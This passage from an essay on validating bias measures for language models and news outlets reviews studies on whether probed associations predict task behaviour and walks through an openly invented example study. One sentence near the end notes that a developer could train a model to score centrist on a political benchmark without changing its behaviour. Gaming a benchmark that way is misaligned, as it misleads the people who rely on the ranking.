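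| Finding | Share of the 90 tests |
|---|---|
| Examine only the general-purpose model, not a use of it | 68% |
| Do not make clear how a good model would behave | 22% |
| Do not make clear which bias they measure | 11% |
| Use prompts written by the paper's authors or borrowed from another paper | 66% |
| Give no reason for the words that represent each group | 71% |
| Do not list those words | 20% |
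| Use only one model | 42% |

The lack of a desired outcome is the most serious of these faults, because without one nobody can judge whether a score is good or bad. Another 26% of tests treated less positive text about a group as bias. These tests can miss stereotypes that sound like compliments, such as "lovely" and "sweet" for women politicians. Most of the classification relied on one reader per paper, but the team gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so the figures may understate the problems.

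Faulborn and colleagues (2025) base their measure of political bias on the idea in political science that an ideology is a stable set of connected views. By their definition, a model that argues for both sides has no political bias, so they put each statement to the models together with its political opposite.

### Choosing a yardstick

The most convenient benchmarks for validating a measure of news content don't measure content themselves. Audience surveys describe readers, and a newspaper with good football coverage may keep its conservative readers for years after its politics pages have moved left. AllSides describes the perceived leaning of a whole outlet, which can reflect its reputation as well as its recent articles. A sound measure of content should roughly agree with both, but a perfect match would be suspicious because an outlet's readership and reputation can differ from what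 its articles say.

Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence if they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other risk scores that treat arrests as crimes, and that this would give false reassurance. Similarly, a model's rating of an outlet could match a human rater's because the model's is based on the outlet's name and the rater's on its reputation, rather than on the articles.

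The best yardstick for content is a set of passages from the same text, judged by people who can't see which outlet published them. Such coders disagree, so a study should report their agreement, often as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In Faulborn and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled agreement with each questionnaire statement as left- or right-wing, with a kappa of 0.77. For the stance of models' written answers, kappa was 0.68. This agreement is respectable, but it shows that two informed readers can disagree about even a short political statement, and news passages are usually harder to label.

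Coders also have political views, and kappa can't detect a prejudice they share. Two supporters of Party Y may agree perfectly that a passage exposes Party X's corruption. Researchers can recruit coders from both parties and publish each group's results separately. If both groups find the same difference between outlets, the coders' politics probably don't explain it.

Language models are a cheaper alternative to human coders, but they are measuring instruments too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models that judge text. Dutta and colleagues rightly compared GPT-4o with trained raters before relying on its ratings of television transcripts.

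### Do associations predict behaviour?

Claims that a model causes harm often assume that its biased associations will affect its behaviour in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured the change with WEAT, and used them to build systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, bias in the embeddings did not reliably correlate with bias in the finished systems.

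Some of this disagreement came from the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tests of the finished systems. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a bias score that had correlated strongly with a system's behaviour showed almost no correlation (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed it on different sentences from those in the task.

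In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) provide the most relevant evidence for masked models. They trained RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before that training, they used templates to measure its associations, with Kurita and colleagues' corrected score for occupations and the negativity of the predicted words for social groups. These scores correlated with the finished classifiers' biases at 0.43 and 0.59, which seems to support the use of probes.

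Steed and colleagues then replaced RoBERTa's learned weights with random ones before training the classifiers. This erased the associations RoBERTa had learned, yet the new classifiers' biases still correlated with the original classifiers' biases at 0.93 for occupations and 0.64 for toxic comments. The data for each task explained most of the original link between RoBERTa's associations and the classifiers' biases. In the biographies, a 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in how often the classifier recognised women relative to men. Removing a sizeable association from RoBERTa went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. Balancing the number of men and women in the biographies didn't remove the bias either, so it probably came from subtler differences in how the biographies described them.

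If a company trains RoBERTa to flag abuse of politicians, its labelled examples may matter much more than how the original model completes "Republicans are [blank]". Feng and colleagues did find that further training on partisan text affected later classifiers, but only slightly.

By contrast, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that two measures of gender bias were strongly correlated in generative models. Both measured how much more often a model linked each of 40 occupations with "he" than with "she", one using the model's next-word probabilities and the other its answers to multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.94 or more in all four models.

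This shows that prompting doesn't remove a model's associations, but it is a fairly easy test because only the format changed, while the weights, the sentences and the score stayed the same. A high correlation also doesn't mean the bias stayed the same size. In the largest Llama 3 model, the bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a direct question.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, used a task very different from the probe. In the probe, eight generative models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 5, distributed 100 points among universities or schools of different status for people with particular Chilean surnames. In the task, the models scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an upper-class surname and with a common one, in otherwise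 identical files.

Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status than the common ones, but its scores for the applicants differed by only 0.01 points. Rare surnames without upper-class associations got far fewer points for status, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the association. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was small enough to count as practically zero by the limit Abdullah X had set in advance, a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were borderline or too imprecise to classify.

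Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, a 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this correlation is weak evidence either way. The near-zero decision effects in models with strong associations are better evidence. Those effects may still depend on the task, since each file contained clear information about merit, and a surname could matter more when a model has little other information.

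Debevc and colleagues assigned political roles to generative models and had them detect hate speech. The role had less effect than the model's size or the group under attack, and the Political Compass quadrant assigned to a model did not translate simply into a bias in the task. Overall, an association is a reasonable guide to behaviour when the task closely resembles the probe, and a poor one otherwise, so a particular system is best tested for bias on the task it performs.

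### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose a team suspects that Outlet A links Party X with corruption. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team first writes down a hypothesis that a probe can test: in stories that both outlets covered in 2025, Outlet A links Party X with corruption more strongly, relative to Party Y, than Outlet B does. The score is a difference between two differences:

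gap = [log P(corrupt | X, A) − log P(corrupt | Y, A)] − [log P(corrupt | X, B) − log P(corrupt | Y, B)]

Here P(corrupt | X, A) is the total probability that Outlet A's model assigns to a fixed list of words for corruption in a sentence about Party X. Comparing Party X with Party Y removes an outlet's general tendency to use such words, and comparing Outlet A with Outlet B removes what both outlets say about the parties.

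Before training, the team draws 20 templates at random from a third outlet's reports and discards sentences that don't make sense for both parties. It also fixes the word list and decides that a gap below 0.10 would be too small to matter. The team publishes this plan and follows it, even when that is inconvenient. Abdullah X had planned to run extra robustness checks only if spending stayed under $6.75. Spending reached $7.10, so the study reports that the checks were not run instead of presenting a selection of them.

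The team trains two copies of each of ten base models, one on each outlet's matched articles. The average gap is 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.67 that accounts for the choice of both templates and base models. Because e^0.40 is about 1.5, the ratio of Party X's probability to Party Y's is about 1.5 times as high in Outlet A's models as in Outlet B's. When the team shuffles the articles between the outlets 19 times, the gap never exceeds 0.22 in either direction. The team also plants an association in the text as a check, and the models detect it.

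The team also tested four other qualities. With five tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, if the tests are independent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05 / 5.

| Quality | p-value | Limit | Result |
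|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 0.004 | 0.01 | significant |
| Extreme | 0.03 | 0.02 | not significant |
| Incompetent | 0.04 | 0.03 | not significant |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.04 | not significant |
| Cruel | 0.61 | 0.05 | not significant |

Without the correction, the team would have reported three hostile associations instead of one.

Next, coders read 2,000 passages, 500 for each combination of outlet and party and no more than one from any article. The team has removed the names of the outlets and parties. Half of the coders support Party X and half support Party Y, and one from each side reads every passage. They agree on 93% of passages, but because only 12% present a party as corrupt, they would agree on 79% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or 0.67. After discussion of the disagreements, these are the shares of passages that present the party as corrupt:

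| Passages | Party X | Party Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A, all | 18% | 9% | 9 points |
| Outlet B, all | 11% | 10% | 1 point |
| Outlet A, in its own voice | 6% | 3% | 3 points |
| Outlet B, in its own voice | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

Across all passages, the difference between the outlets is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14, so the readers confirm the direction of the models' result. For passages in the outlets' own voice, the difference is only 2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 5, so most of the overall difference comes from accusations that Outlet A quotes.

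The team can now write, "In stories that both outlets covered in 2025, Outlet A associated Party X with corruption more strongly, relative to Party Y, than Outlet B did, largely through quoted accusations." It can't yet write that Outlet A is biased, because that depends on the standard used to judge coverage. If the standard is equal treatment, Outlet A departs from it by presenting Party X as corrupt twice as often as Party Y. But suppose the parties are the same size and prosecutors charged 12 politicians from Party X and six from Party Y that year. If coverage should match the number of politicians charged, Outlet A's is proportionate and Outlet B's understates the difference. Charges are an imperfect standard too, because prosecutors may favour a party.

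A claim about harm would need a separate experiment. The team could randomly assign people to read one outlet's reports on the same stories, with the outlet's name removed, and then ask them how many politicians from each party faced charges. If Outlet A's readers overestimated the number for Party X and Outlet B's readers did not, that would be evidence that Outlet A's coverage misleads people.

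### Exploratory use and published rankings

Few researchers could do all this for every idea, and they don't need to. A probe that only suggests which passages to read can be unreliable and still save time, because researchers will find its mistakes when they read the passages. The model that named water as Chennai's biggest problem was useful in this way. Researchers also had a more modest use for WEAT at first. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recount in their study of embeddings that it was first used to show that embeddings reproduce associations known from psychology, and only later to predict bias in applications.

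This defence no longer holds once someone publishes the scores as a ranking, since most people who see it will never read the passages. A published ranking can have consequences like those of the teacher ratings, which school districts used to decide who kept their jobs, often with no way for teachers to appeal. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, who lost a teaching job after a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. The ratings also encouraged teachers to focus on the tests.

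An unvalidated ranking of news outlets could do similar damage if advertisers or social media platforms relied on it. Small outlets would be especially at risk because a model has less of their text to learn from, so their scores would vary more by chance. If models were ranked, a developer could train one to score near the centre of the Political Compass without changing how it summarises the news. Publishing an interval for each score, and grouping outlets or models that the data can't separate, would prevent some of these errors. Publishing the underlying passages or answers would also let an outlet or developer challenge its ranking.
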